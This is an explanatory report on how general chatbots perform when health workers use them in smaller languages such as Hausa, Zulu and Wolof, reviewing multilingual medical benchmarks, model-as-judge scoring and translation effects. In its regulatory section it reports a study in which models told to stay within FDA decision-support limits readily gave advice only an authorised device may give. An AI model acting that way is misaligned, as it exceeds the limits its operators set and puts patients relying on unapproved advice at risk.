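# Safety of general chatbots in clinical use for speakers of smaller languages

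## How a chatbot enters a consultation held in a smaller language

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI product built for many purposes that no regulator has approved as a medical device. It runs on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Doctors, nurses and community health workers (people with short training who give basic care and referrals where they live) now ask these chatbots clinical questions. Many of these health workers treat patients who speak Hausa, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or another language on which the models have had little training. Whether this is safe depends on the chatbot's answers, on what happens to the patient's words before they reach the chatbot, and on what happens to the advice after it comes back.

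### General chatbots and approved decision support

Decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. EU and UK rules require the maker of such software to demonstrate safety and performance, and to test each later change before releasing it, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. US rules are looser. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which kinds.

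A general chatbot falls outside all this because its maker does not offer it for clinical decisions. OpenAI describes even the health section of ChatGPT as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company's terms of use, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, forbid tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Because a nurse is a licensed professional, that wording does little to stop nurses from using the chatbot. Disclaimers also do not change what the software produces. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested two popular models that had been told to stay within the FDA's rules. Both readily gave the kind of advice that only an authorised device may give, though no language model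 was authorised at the time.

Chatbot makers sell or give away versions for clinicians, but these mostly don't reach the people this report concerns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* opened only to verified clinicians in the United States, with other countries to follow. In September 2026 OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, announced with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that it would extend its service to physicians in poorer countries of Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*). *Anthropic Is Taking Medical AI Global With a New Partnership* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the plan covers some 100 countries, including Uganda, Sudan and Angola. However, the service is for physicians, who are in short supply in these countries.

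A medical label does not guarantee better answers. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) noted that outsiders rarely test specialised clinical tools, and found that three general models beat two of these tools on 1,000 test items. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes a heated dispute over that finding.

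Typically, a health worker uses a chatbot on a personal phone with a free account. This is informal use, meaning clinical use that no employer, health ministry or regulator has approved or monitors. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such use is growing among clinicians in countries like Nigeria, often without clear information about the risks. Ten of the 36 health workers recruited for the study in Lagos had already used ChatGPT for medical purposes. When the researchers asked all 36 to answer patients' questions with its help, without training them, most typed the question in word for word. Informal use also leaves no record for a supervisor to check, so a bad answer can harm a patient without anyone linking the harm to the chatbot.

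### Why a language with millions of speakers can be "smaller"

The term "smaller language" covers any language in which chatbots have been trained on little text and rarely tested, however many people speak it. Examples include Zulu, Georgian, Basque and Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers.

A model learns mainly from text, so the amount written in a language matters more than the number of people who speak it. Where universities, ministries and medical colleges work in English, people can talk about illness in Hausa all their lives while treatment guidelines, textbooks and drug leaflets exist only in English. The training data then contains plenty of medical text and some Hausa, but very little medical text in Hausa.

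The imbalance shows up in the number of tokens a language model uses. Tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) put the same clinical questions to models in English and in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The answers had similar numbers of words, but took 905 tokens on average in English and 1,173 in Kinyarwanda, about 30% more. The extra tokens make each answer more expensive, but do not by themselves make it worse.

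The shortage of tests is a separate problem from the shortage of text. A current model may well be good at medicine in Hausa, but if nobody has tested it, neither the health worker nor the ministry that employs her can know.

### Four routes, one patient

A chatbot can enter a consultation held in a smaller language in four ways. The clinician may listen to the patient in the local language and ask the chatbot in English. The clinician may ask the chatbot in the local language. The chatbot may interpret between clinician and patient. Or the clinician may pass on the chatbot's English advice in the local language.

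In an invented case, a woman who is seven months pregnant and speaks only Hausa comes to a health post in northern Nigeria. She says she has had a fever for two days, her head hurts badly, and the baby has been "sleeping" since yesterday. The health worker has a thermometer, some malaria tests and a phone. The remark about the baby is the most important, because a baby that stops moving may be in danger. Together with the fever and the headache, it means the woman should go to hospital today.

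Suppose first that the health worker speaks Hausa and asks in English. She types, "Pregnant 7 months, fever 2 days, headache, what medicine?" She has left out the detail about the baby, perhaps because she was in a hurry or because "baby sleeping" looked like good news in English. The chatbot may then give an excellent answer to the wrong question. Testing its Hausa would not reveal this problem, because her message was in English. The answer may also be unsuited to her clinic, such as advice to order blood cultures at a post without a laboratory. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues warn in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that models learn mostly from the health systems of rich countries and may fit poorly with the diseases and resources of poorer ones.

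This is probably a common route, although there is little direct evidence. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba chatted with a bot for five minutes about university life and five about local food and culture. Many people on these islands speak Papiamentu, a Creole with little online text, but both conversations were mostly in English. This may not hold for clinicians. In Rwanda, the choice of language seems to depend on training. When Rutunda and colleagues let clinicians write their advice in English or Kinyarwanda, the general practitioners preferred English and the nurses preferred Kinyarwanda.

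If the health worker asks in Hausa, the chatbot can receive the woman's own words, including "sleeping", but its answer depends on whether it interprets that word as a Hausa-speaking midwife would. It may also misinterpret "fever" if the everyday Hausa word also means malaria. It then has to answer in Hausa, although its training data contained few drug instructions in that language.

If a user speaks into the phone instead of typing, the software must first turn speech into text, which can take considerable human help. In the Rwandan study, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda after a day's training, with instructions to find a quiet place and check the microphone. Nurses still rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because the audio was incomplete or inaudible, the account did not follow the agreed structure, or it lacked facts that a clinician would need. The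 nurses did not note which reason applied, so the number rejected for audio problems alone is unknown. Linguists then listened to the accepted recordings and corrected the transcripts, but a health post has no linguists to do this.

In the third case, the health worker comes from the south of the country and speaks no Hausa, so the chatbot interprets. It translates the woman's sentence as "the baby is asleep", and the health worker nods. This is the riskiest arrangement, because neither person can check the translation. A clinician may recognise strange medical advice, but a fluent mistranslation gives her no sign that anything is wrong. The chatbot can also mistranslate the health worker's questions, so that she asks about bleeding or fits and the woman answers a slightly different question. Rutunda and colleagues judged GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, good enough to translate about half of their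 questions into English, but they had linguists compare its translations with the original recordings.

Finally, even if every earlier step has gone well and the screen shows sound advice in English, the health worker still has to say it in Hausa. The advice might be to go to hospital now, to start a particular medicine first at a specified dose if transport will take hours, and not to take ibuprofen. The condition about transport is easily lost in a spoken summary, and the woman may go home with the tablets, believing that they are the treatment. Because this error happens after the chat has ended, anyone who later read the conversation on the phone would find nothing wrong with it.

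In practice the routes combine. A clinician who asks in English usually has to pass the advice on in the local language, so a person translates both the question and the answer. A test that puts written Hausa questions to a model is directly relevant to clinicians who ask in Hausa, but much less so to health workers who translate in their heads, who may be more common.

### Who gives the care, and what to compare a chatbot with

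Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures come from Agweyu and colleagues' report of their trial of a chatbot-like assistant in Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care. Several African countries have even fewer physicians, with less than one per 10,000 people, according to Fisher's *AI and Community Health Workers* (2024).

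Other staff fill the gap. Community health officers and extension workers made up 42% of Nigeria's primary care workforce, according to *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* (2018). The extension workers train for three years. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. The invented case is typical of what these workers face, since malaria and the health of mothers and newborns were the two most common named topics in the questions the Rwandan workers recorded.

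Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths in low- and middle-income countries that health care could have prevented occur among people who had already reached the health system. Mistakes are already common in existing care.

The fair comparison for a chatbot is the care the patient would otherwise get. Comparing its answer in Hausa with a London obstetrician's shows how far it falls short of the ideal, but a woman at a health post would not otherwise see that obstetrician. Rutunda and colleagues therefore had Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answer the same questions as the models. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) did much the same with Kenyan clinicians in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*.

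The decisive comparison is between the same community health worker with and without the chatbot. The Rwandan doctors and nurses in these comparisons stood in for a telephone advice service that did not exist. A community health worker usually has only her own judgement and perhaps a printed guideline.

Comparing a chatbot with the local standard of care can also excuse too much. A badly trained nurse makes mistakes with her own patients, but a model that misreads a Hausa phrase will probably misread it for everyone who types it, in every district at once. A chatbot could therefore perform better than the average clinician and still have a fault that a ministry should refuse to accept.

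### Too much trust and too little

An answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when one's own judgement would have been better. In the invented case, the health worker is uneasy about the quiet baby but dismisses her concern after reading confidently worded advice to give paracetamol and rest. Under-reliance is the opposite error of ignoring correct advice from a machine. In another version of the case, the chatbot recommends going to hospital that day, but she gives paracetamol anyway because she has seen many fevers and the road is bad.

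Reducing either overreliance or underreliance on a chatbot can increase the other. A stern warning that the chatbot makes mistakes will lead people to reject some bad answers and, very likely, some good ones. Language may complicate this further, since a health worker could reject medically sound advice because the Hausa is clumsy, or miss an error because the English is polished.

Munnee and colleagues found a hint that training matters. After using ChatGPT, the Lagos participants rated the statement that they had sometimes disagreed with it, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The median was 2.5 for doctors and for nurses, but 1 for extension workers, meaning that they almost never disagreed with it. This could be automation bias, but it could equally be that the answers were fine and the extension workers, who had rated the questions as harder than the others did, were right to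 welcome them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require showing participants answers already known to be wrong.

Estimating the risk to patients requires evidence on three factors, which multiply: how much worse a chatbot's answers are in a smaller language, how often clinicians catch the bad ones, and how widely clinicians use chatbots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians consult a chatbot in 2,000 cases and that 3% of the answers contain a critical failure, an error that could cause serious harm if followed, such as a missed emergency or a wrong dose. That is 60 answers. If clinicians catch two thirds of them, 20 patients are at risk. If the failure rate in a smaller language is 6% and clinicians catch only one third, the number at risk rises to 80. The two changes together quadruple the number, while either alone would only double it. A full assessment would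 also have to count the patients whom the chatbot's good answers saved from an ordinary human mistake.

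## Medical test questions translated into many languages

The drop in the quality of a chatbot's answers in a smaller language is the easiest of the three factors to measure, because no patient or clinician has to take part. Researchers translate medical questions with known answers, give a language model every version and compare the scores.

### How such a test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers or marking rules. A multilingual benchmark has the same questions in several languages. If a model tends to get them right in English and wrong in Zulu, either its Zulu is worse or the translation is bad. The difference between its English and Zulu scores is the language gap.

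The questions come in a few formats. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark in nine languages, includes a multiple-choice question about what the motor end-plate connects to a motor neuron. The correct answer, out of five, is "skeletal muscle". In natural language inference, the model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it (some sets also allow "neither"). For instance, the first statement may describe an experiment with the ulcer drug sucralfate in rats, while the second is a conclusion about another substance, tubastatin A. The correct answer is "contradiction". For open-ended questions, the model answers in its own words.

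A simple program can mark the first two formats, because each answer is a single letter, and the score is the percentage correct. Someone has to read free-text answers, and doctors who know Zulu and have time to mark thousands of them are hard to find. Researchers therefore often use a second language model as a judge, which awards points using the question, a reference answer and a marking guide.

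### Nine languages and fourteen models

The *HealMed* team worked for two years with 23 physicians and other medical experts. It took 1,000 English items from nine existing question sets: 300 multiple-choice questions, 300 inference items and 400 open-ended questions. Software translated them into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. For each translation, one medical expert fluent in English and the target language rated and corrected it, and a second, equally fluent expert independently rated the original translation and checked the correction.

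The team tested 14 models on the multiple-choice and inference items. Five were proprietary, available only through their makers' services: GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The other nine were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and three of those had extra medical training. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, came out on 30 June 2026, so the results do not cover the models of autumn 2026.

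*HealMed* compared average scores in six well-resourced languages with those in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in the second group, and the medically specialised models scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower. Compared with English, the average score across all 14 models was 5.9 points lower in Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu.

The last figure is easy to misread. The table below, calculated from *HealMed*'s full results, gives the average percentage of correct answers for nine of the models across the six multiple-choice and inference sets.

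| Model | Type | English | Swahili | Zulu | Points lost in Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 84.2 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | proprietary | 88.7 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 7.8 |
| o4-mini | proprietary | 87.4 | 82.3 | 77.6 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | 88.8 | 84.7 | 78.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | proprietary | 85.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 70.8 | 61.3 | 49.8 | 21.0 |
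| MedGemma 27B | open-weight, medical | 76.9 | 60.7 | 41.0 | 35.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | open-weight, medical | 80.7 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open-weight | 77.0 | 45.3 | 25.7 | 51.3 |

The five proprietary models lost 9.4 points in Zulu on average, and the nine open-weight models lost 39.7, which gives an average loss of 28.9 across all 14. With ten proprietary and four open-weight models performing at the same levels, the average loss would have been about 18 points. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and it is a poor guide to how well a particular chatbot will work for a nurse.

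Even the strongest models make more mistakes in some smaller languages, and a drop of a few percentage points in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in mistakes. GPT-5.4 got 15.8% of the items wrong in English and 21.4% in Zulu, about a third more. The share of wrong answers almost doubled for Claude Sonnet 5, from 14.2% to 27.4%, and for Claude Opus 4.8, from 11.2% to 21.4%. In Swahili the increase was much smaller. These error rates don't measure critical failures, because a mistake about embryology counts as much on the exam as a mistake about a dose.

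Grouping languages can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 5's gap between the two groups was only 5.5 points, because *HealMed* counted Thai as a lower-resource language and the model did nearly as well in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese. The 13-point gap is more relevant to a Zulu speaker.

The lowest scores may not reflect medical knowledge. Qwen3 32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, answered one of 75 questions correctly in the Zulu version of MedExpQA, a set drawn from Spanish medical exams. Random guessing among five options would have produced about 15 correct answers. The model probably didn't follow the Zulu instruction to reply with a single letter. Failing to follow instructions in Zulu would also cause trouble for users, but it is a different fault from not knowing which drug to give.

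### Written answers and the model that marked them

Open-ended questions are closer to what a health worker asks. *HealMed* tested ten of the models on its 400 open-ended questions, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and all three medical models. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with the reference answer, agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety. The overall score was the average of these five scores.

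The share of answers scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English, 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The judge found wrong or misleading medical terms in 64.2% of the Zulu answers, and grammar or wording faults serious enough to obscure the meaning in 52.7%. In 30.9% of the Zulu answers, the model replied in the wrong language or mixed languages. The safety score was 2 or lower, which in the marking guide means possible moderate harm or worse, for 22.5% of the Zulu answers and 16.6% of the Swahili ones.

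These shares cover ten models, eight of which were open-weight. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the well-resourced languages and 4.35 in the other group. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.35 points lower in the second group. If only 10% of the Zulu answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had scored below 3, about 72% of the answers from the other eight models would have had to score below 3 to produce the overall 59.7%.

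Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o, an older model that the team included in this check, declined 2% of the Zulu questions, and GPT-5.4 declined none.

How far to trust all this depends on the judge. The team had medical experts mark 45 answers in each of three languages, using the same guide as GPT-5.5, with these results:

| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Judge within one point of experts | Concordance |
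|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

The concordance coefficient is 1 when two markers always give the same score and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The judge agreed well with the experts in Thai, but its scores in Japanese were almost useless for predicting theirs. Part of the disagreement arose because the judge was stricter. For example, one Japanese answer listed the general advantages and drawbacks of methods of reading DNA. The expert gave it 4.6, but the judge gave it 3.8 because it did not compare the individual technologies.

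Nobody made this comparison in Swahili or Zulu, the two languages with the worst results. Across the ten models, the average score was 1.26 points lower in Zulu than in English. If the judge was accurate in English but marked Zulu answers down by 0.76 points, as it did Japanese answers, that error alone would account for more than half of the difference.

There is some evidence against this explanation. A judge that marked all Zulu answers harshly would have marked down GPT-5.4 too, yet GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in Zulu (4.23) than in English (4.10). But GPT-5.4 and the judge come from the same company, so this result may itself be biased. Simple favouritism seems unlikely, because in English the judge rated the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 higher. The greater concern is that both models may misunderstand a Zulu word in the same way, in which case the judge would mark the mistake as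 correct.

GPT-5.4's steady scores for written answers are therefore weaker evidence than its multiple-choice results, which were graded against a fixed answer key. Ratings by clinicians who speak the language, like those in the Rwandan study, avoid this problem.

### Wolof and Yoruba

Some languages are much harder for models than Swahili and Zulu. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, including Wolof, which is widely spoken in Senegal, and Yoruba, one of Nigeria's main languages. Their benchmark, GlobMed-Bench, uses the same six multiple-choice and inference sets as *HealMed*, but with 9,670 items per language instead of 600. Each model answered every item five times, which produced more than 32 million answers in total.

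The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over all 12 languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 77.25%, just ahead of o4-mini with 77.22%. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 74.74%. GPT-5 scored 75.98%, but Yang and colleagues ran it at its "minimal" reasoning setting, so it could probably have done better.

The range behind these averages is again very wide. The next table shows results on MedNLI, a set of inference questions that doctors wrote from the notes of hospital patients. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.

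| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 65.7 | 54.1 | 43.2 |
| o4-mini | 88.8 | 79.1 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7 | 68.4 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.5 | 67.1 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 71.9 | 55.6 | 38.7 | 24.5 |

GPT-5 lost 6 points in Swahili and 43 in Wolof. A ministry in Senegal could therefore learn almost nothing about Wolof from a good Swahili result, even though both count as smaller languages. The ranking of the models also changes with the language. OpenAI's o4-mini was the best of these five in English and Zulu but the worst in Wolof, where it scored below chance.

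Some of the scores are not plausible measures of understanding. BioNLI, the inference set with the rat experiments, has only two possible answers per item, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 58.4% in English and 69.3% in Wolof. It is unlikely to read Wolof better than English. It probably gave the same answer to most of the items it could not follow, and that answer happened to be correct more often. MedReason-8B, a small medical model, scored 1.7% on the same test in Spanish. Misunderstanding Spanish would not explain a score so far below chance, so the model must have been replying in a form that the marking program did not accept.

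*HealMed*'s machine translations came from the GlobMed collection for every language except Thai, so GlobMed-Bench does not independently confirm its results. *HealMed*'s experts changed few words in the Zulu versions, so the two benchmarks should agree closely where they tested the same model on the same set, but often they do not. On MedNLI, o4-mini scored 21 points lower in Zulu than in English in GlobMed-Bench, and 11 points lower in *HealMed*. The difference was much larger for MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3. On MedExpQA it scored 61.6% in Zulu in one benchmark and 14.7% in the other, although its English scores were nearly the same (82.6% and 84.0%).

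*HealMed* used only 75 questions from that set, but chance in sampling cannot explain a 47-point gap. Each team wrote its own Zulu instructions, and MedGemma may have followed one set and not the other. In *HealMed*, MedGemma beat the ordinary Gemma 3 in English but fell behind it in Zulu, which suggests that medical training in English does not carry over. Yang and colleagues found MedGemma ahead in all 12 languages, so whether medical training helps in Zulu seems to depend on how the instructions are worded. Both studies show that such training does not guarantee better results, since several other medical models in GlobMed-Bench did worse than the general models they came from.

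In a test closer to practice, Yang and colleagues put 30 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking rules written by physicians, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The language gap persisted. However, a model marked the English answers, while two medical experts marked each answer in the other five languages, so differences from the English scores may partly reflect who did the marking. The comparison of Swahili and Yoruba with French, Japanese and Korean is fairer.

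### Is English always best?

*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, a workshop study, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two multilingual benchmarks. Scores were lower in several languages with less training text, especially on questions about where organs are in the body or with culturally specific terms. But scores were not always highest in English.

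One reason may be that the questions in XMedBench, the medical benchmark in that study, differ between languages, as *HealMed* notes in a comparison of benchmarks. Some are exam questions that people wrote in different languages, and others are machine translations. If the Spanish exam is easier than the American one, a model can score higher in Spanish without being better at Spanish, so such a result is weak evidence against an English advantage.

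Switzerland provides a cleaner comparison, because its medical students can sit the same licensing exam in German, French or Italian. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of 114 practice questions, using versions prepared by professional medical translators. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 87%. The models did best in German, a measurable difference even among three well-resourced European languages with expert translations. Instructions in English generally improved the scores, but made little difference for the best models.

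A question's original language also seems to matter. Yang and colleagues found that when questions were first written in English, models scored significantly lower in most other languages, including well-resourced ones. When the original was Spanish, scores differed much less between the well-resourced languages. Some of the apparent advantage of English may therefore be due to losses in translation. Models did badly in Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof in both cases, but none of the question sets was first written in an African language, so these languages never had the advantage of being the original.

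Several of the English question sets have been public for years, so the models' training data may have included some of the questions and their answers. This would raise English scores and widen the apparent gap. The Swiss website never publishes its answer key, so the problem is unlikely there.

### What a translation does to the score

A model may give a wrong answer in Zulu because the question was badly translated. The reviewers' instructions in *HealMed* give the example of "bachelor's degree" translated as "single man's degree". In a medical question, one error like this can make the correct option wrong or the question meaningless.

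*HealMed* tested the same 14 models on both the raw machine translations and the corrected versions. It used the English questions, which were identical both times, to adjust for changes unrelated to translation. After correction, scores changed by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any well-resourced language. Some scores rose and others fell, so correction did not simply make the questions easier.

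This effect is surprisingly large given that the translations were already good. The experts rated them above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness, and the corrections changed only 1.8% of the words in Swahili and 1.1% in Zulu. In German, the corrections changed 12.1% of the words, partly to repair formatting, but the scores changed less.

Some of the change in scores between versions is probably due to chance. Each model answered each question once per version, at settings that allow its answers to vary. If a model guessed among four options on 75 questions, its score would change by an average of 5 to 6 points between attempts, even with identical wording. Many of the open-weight models were close to guessing in Zulu. The English control does not correct for this, because the models were not guessing in English. The 5.8-point figure is therefore best read as the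 combined effect of translation and chance, and separating the two would require repeated runs.

The size of a loss matters more to anyone using the results than its cause. GPT-5.4's loss of 5.7 points in Zulu is about as large as the change in score from correcting the translation, so *HealMed* cannot establish with confidence how much of that loss is due to the model. A loss of 40 or 50 points is too large to dismiss as a translation effect.

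In a comparison of five open-weight models' written answers, by contrast, the judge gave lower scores with the corrected questions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The differences were small (0.15 points at most). *HealMed* suggests that the judge may work better with the literal wording of machine translation. If so, an uncorrected benchmark could slightly overstate how well models handle natural language.

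Translation quality is a bigger concern in GlobMed-Bench, where experts checked only samples. Yang and colleagues translated the questions with Anthropic's Claude models, and a model then criticised and revised the drafts in further rounds. The system also had a medical dictionary for eight well-resourced languages, but not for the African languages. Medical experts then rated 300 translations in each of six languages. French averaged 4.93 out of 5 for accuracy, Swahili 4.41 and Yoruba 3.74. The Yoruba rating is uncertain because the two experts agreed on whether a translation's accuracy was poor, middling or good only 53% of the time.

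Some of the Yoruba gap must therefore come from the questions. This check covered six languages, but not Wolof or Zulu. The Wolof scores are the lowest of all, and we can't tell from them how much is due to the models' weakness and how much to bad Wolof in the questions.

Experts may disagree about what counts as a correct translation. In *HealMed*, a Thai clinician said that Thai doctors keep many technical terms in English because there is no authoritative Thai term and long chemical names are harder to recognise in Thai letters. A translation entirely in Thai could therefore be accurate but look odd to Thai doctors. A Japanese clinician preferred Japanese for most terms but English abbreviations for tests.

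It therefore matters who checks the translations. *HealMed* names its 23 medical experts, and none lists an African affiliation, although the team describes its Swahili and Zulu reviewers as fluent. Fluent speakers abroad can catch mistranslations, but they are less likely to notice a term that no nurse in KwaZulu-Natal would use.

### What exam questions leave out

Translating a medical question changes its language but not its medical content. The multiple-choice questions in *HealMed* come largely from exams in Spain, the United States, China and Taiwan, and its consumer questions came from people writing to the US National Library of Medicine. One open-ended item asks about adding quinoa and spirulina to fish feed. A model could answer every item correctly in Hausa and still give the wrong answer when asked which malaria drug Nigeria recommends in the last months of pregnancy, or what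 to do when the health post has run out of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose testing regional disease patterns and social and cultural context next.

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes HealthBench as 5,000 conversations in several languages, with one theme on adapting advice to local diseases and resources. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so their wording comes from a model rather than from real patients or health workers.

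Translated exam questions also leave out the way patients describe their symptoms. An exam question gives the relevant facts in standard terms and ends with a clear request. The pregnant woman in the invented case said that her baby had been "sleeping". An exam question would have used the term "reduced fetal movements", so the model would not have had to work out what she meant. *HealMed* also allows only one question and one answer. A good chatbot might have asked whether the baby was still moving, but a benchmark of this type gives no credit for asking.

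Writing the questions in each language from the start would solve part of this problem, and it is feasible. For *Afri-MCQA* (2026), native speakers created 7,500 pairs of questions and answers about local culture in 15 African languages, in text and speech. Open-weight models answered almost none of its open-ended questions about pictures correctly when people asked in the local language or aloud. Native speakers could write medical questions the same way.

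Medical benchmarks tend to be published for one language or region at a time. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) covers Swedish, and cites AfriMed-QA (Nimo, Olatunji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of medical questions from across Africa. AfriMed-QA addressed the lack of African medicine in such tests, but its questions are in English, so it cannot measure a language gap. The translated benchmarks can measure that gap but lack African medicine. A Hausa-speaking health worker would need a test that covers African medicine in Hausa, and neither *HealMed* nor GlobMed-Bench includes Hausa or Kinyarwanda.

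For such languages, a general test may be the only guide. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) reviews results in 14 African languages on tasks such as reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. Every model did better in English than on average in the African languages. In a separate test of GPT-4o's language understanding, scores for Zulu and Hausa were in the middle and the score for Wolof was among the lowest. Using these scores to guess that a chatbot's medical answers are about as good in Hausa as in Zulu could be far off. *HealMed* put Swahili and Zulu in the same group, but their average losses differed by more than 13 points.

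## Experiments on why answers get worse and what narrows the gap

A language model may give a worse answer in Zulu than in English because it lacks the medical knowledge, or because it learned that knowledge from English text and fails to retrieve it when asked in Zulu. If the knowledge is missing, someone has to add it, through more training or through documents supplied with the question. If the model can retrieve it only when asked in English, translating the question into English may be enough. Experiments so far suggest that both causes contribute.

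### Too little text

Developers train models largely on text from the web. FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in languages other than English, holds more than 4 billion documents. About 13% are in Russian and 7% in French, but African languages together make up less than 0.5%, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. That share is unevenly distributed, with Moroccan Arabic, Afrikaans and Swahili among the best represented.

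The same report compared the amount of text in 14 African languages with GPT-4o's scores in those languages. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, and Wolof was near the bottom on both. However, 14 languages is a small sample, and a language with little text may also have worse tests. The report attributes Yoruba's low translation scores to known faults in the test set.

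Comparing two models on the same questions avoids that problem. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 125 Spanish medical exam questions in six languages, including Basque and Kazakh. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, are about the same size. Qwen scored higher in English, with 84.0% against Llama's 76.0%, but in Basque it fell to 53.6% while Llama scored 71.2%. If Basque were a hard language for models in general, or the translation were bad, there should have been a large drop in both models' scores. The difference must therefore come from how their developers built them, and Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute it to Qwen's weaker multilingual support.

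### Words in fragments

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The available tokens are taken from the strings that occur most often in a collection of text. Common English words therefore get a token of their own, while words from smaller languages tend to be split into several.

The English term "heart failure" is two common words and probably two tokens. The Basque term is "bihotz-gutxiegitasuna", made up of "bihotz" (heart), "gutxiegi" (too little) and "-tasuna", which works roughly like the English ending "-ness". A tokeniser built on plenty of Basque might split the term into those parts. One built mostly on English might split it into "bih", "otz", "-g", "utx", "ieg", "itas" and "una" (an invented example, as each tokeniser splits words differently). None of these seven pieces means anything by itself, so the model has to learn the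 meaning of the whole string from the times it occurred in training, and a Basque medical term may have occurred very rarely.

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this splitting in Arabic exam questions. The tokenisers of five models needed 2.1 to 2.5 tokens per Arabic word, but only 1.5 to 1.6 per English word. A tokeniser designed for Arabic showed the reverse, needing 1.8 tokens per Arabic word and 2.8 per English word, so the disadvantage comes from which language the tokeniser was designed for rather than from Arabic itself.

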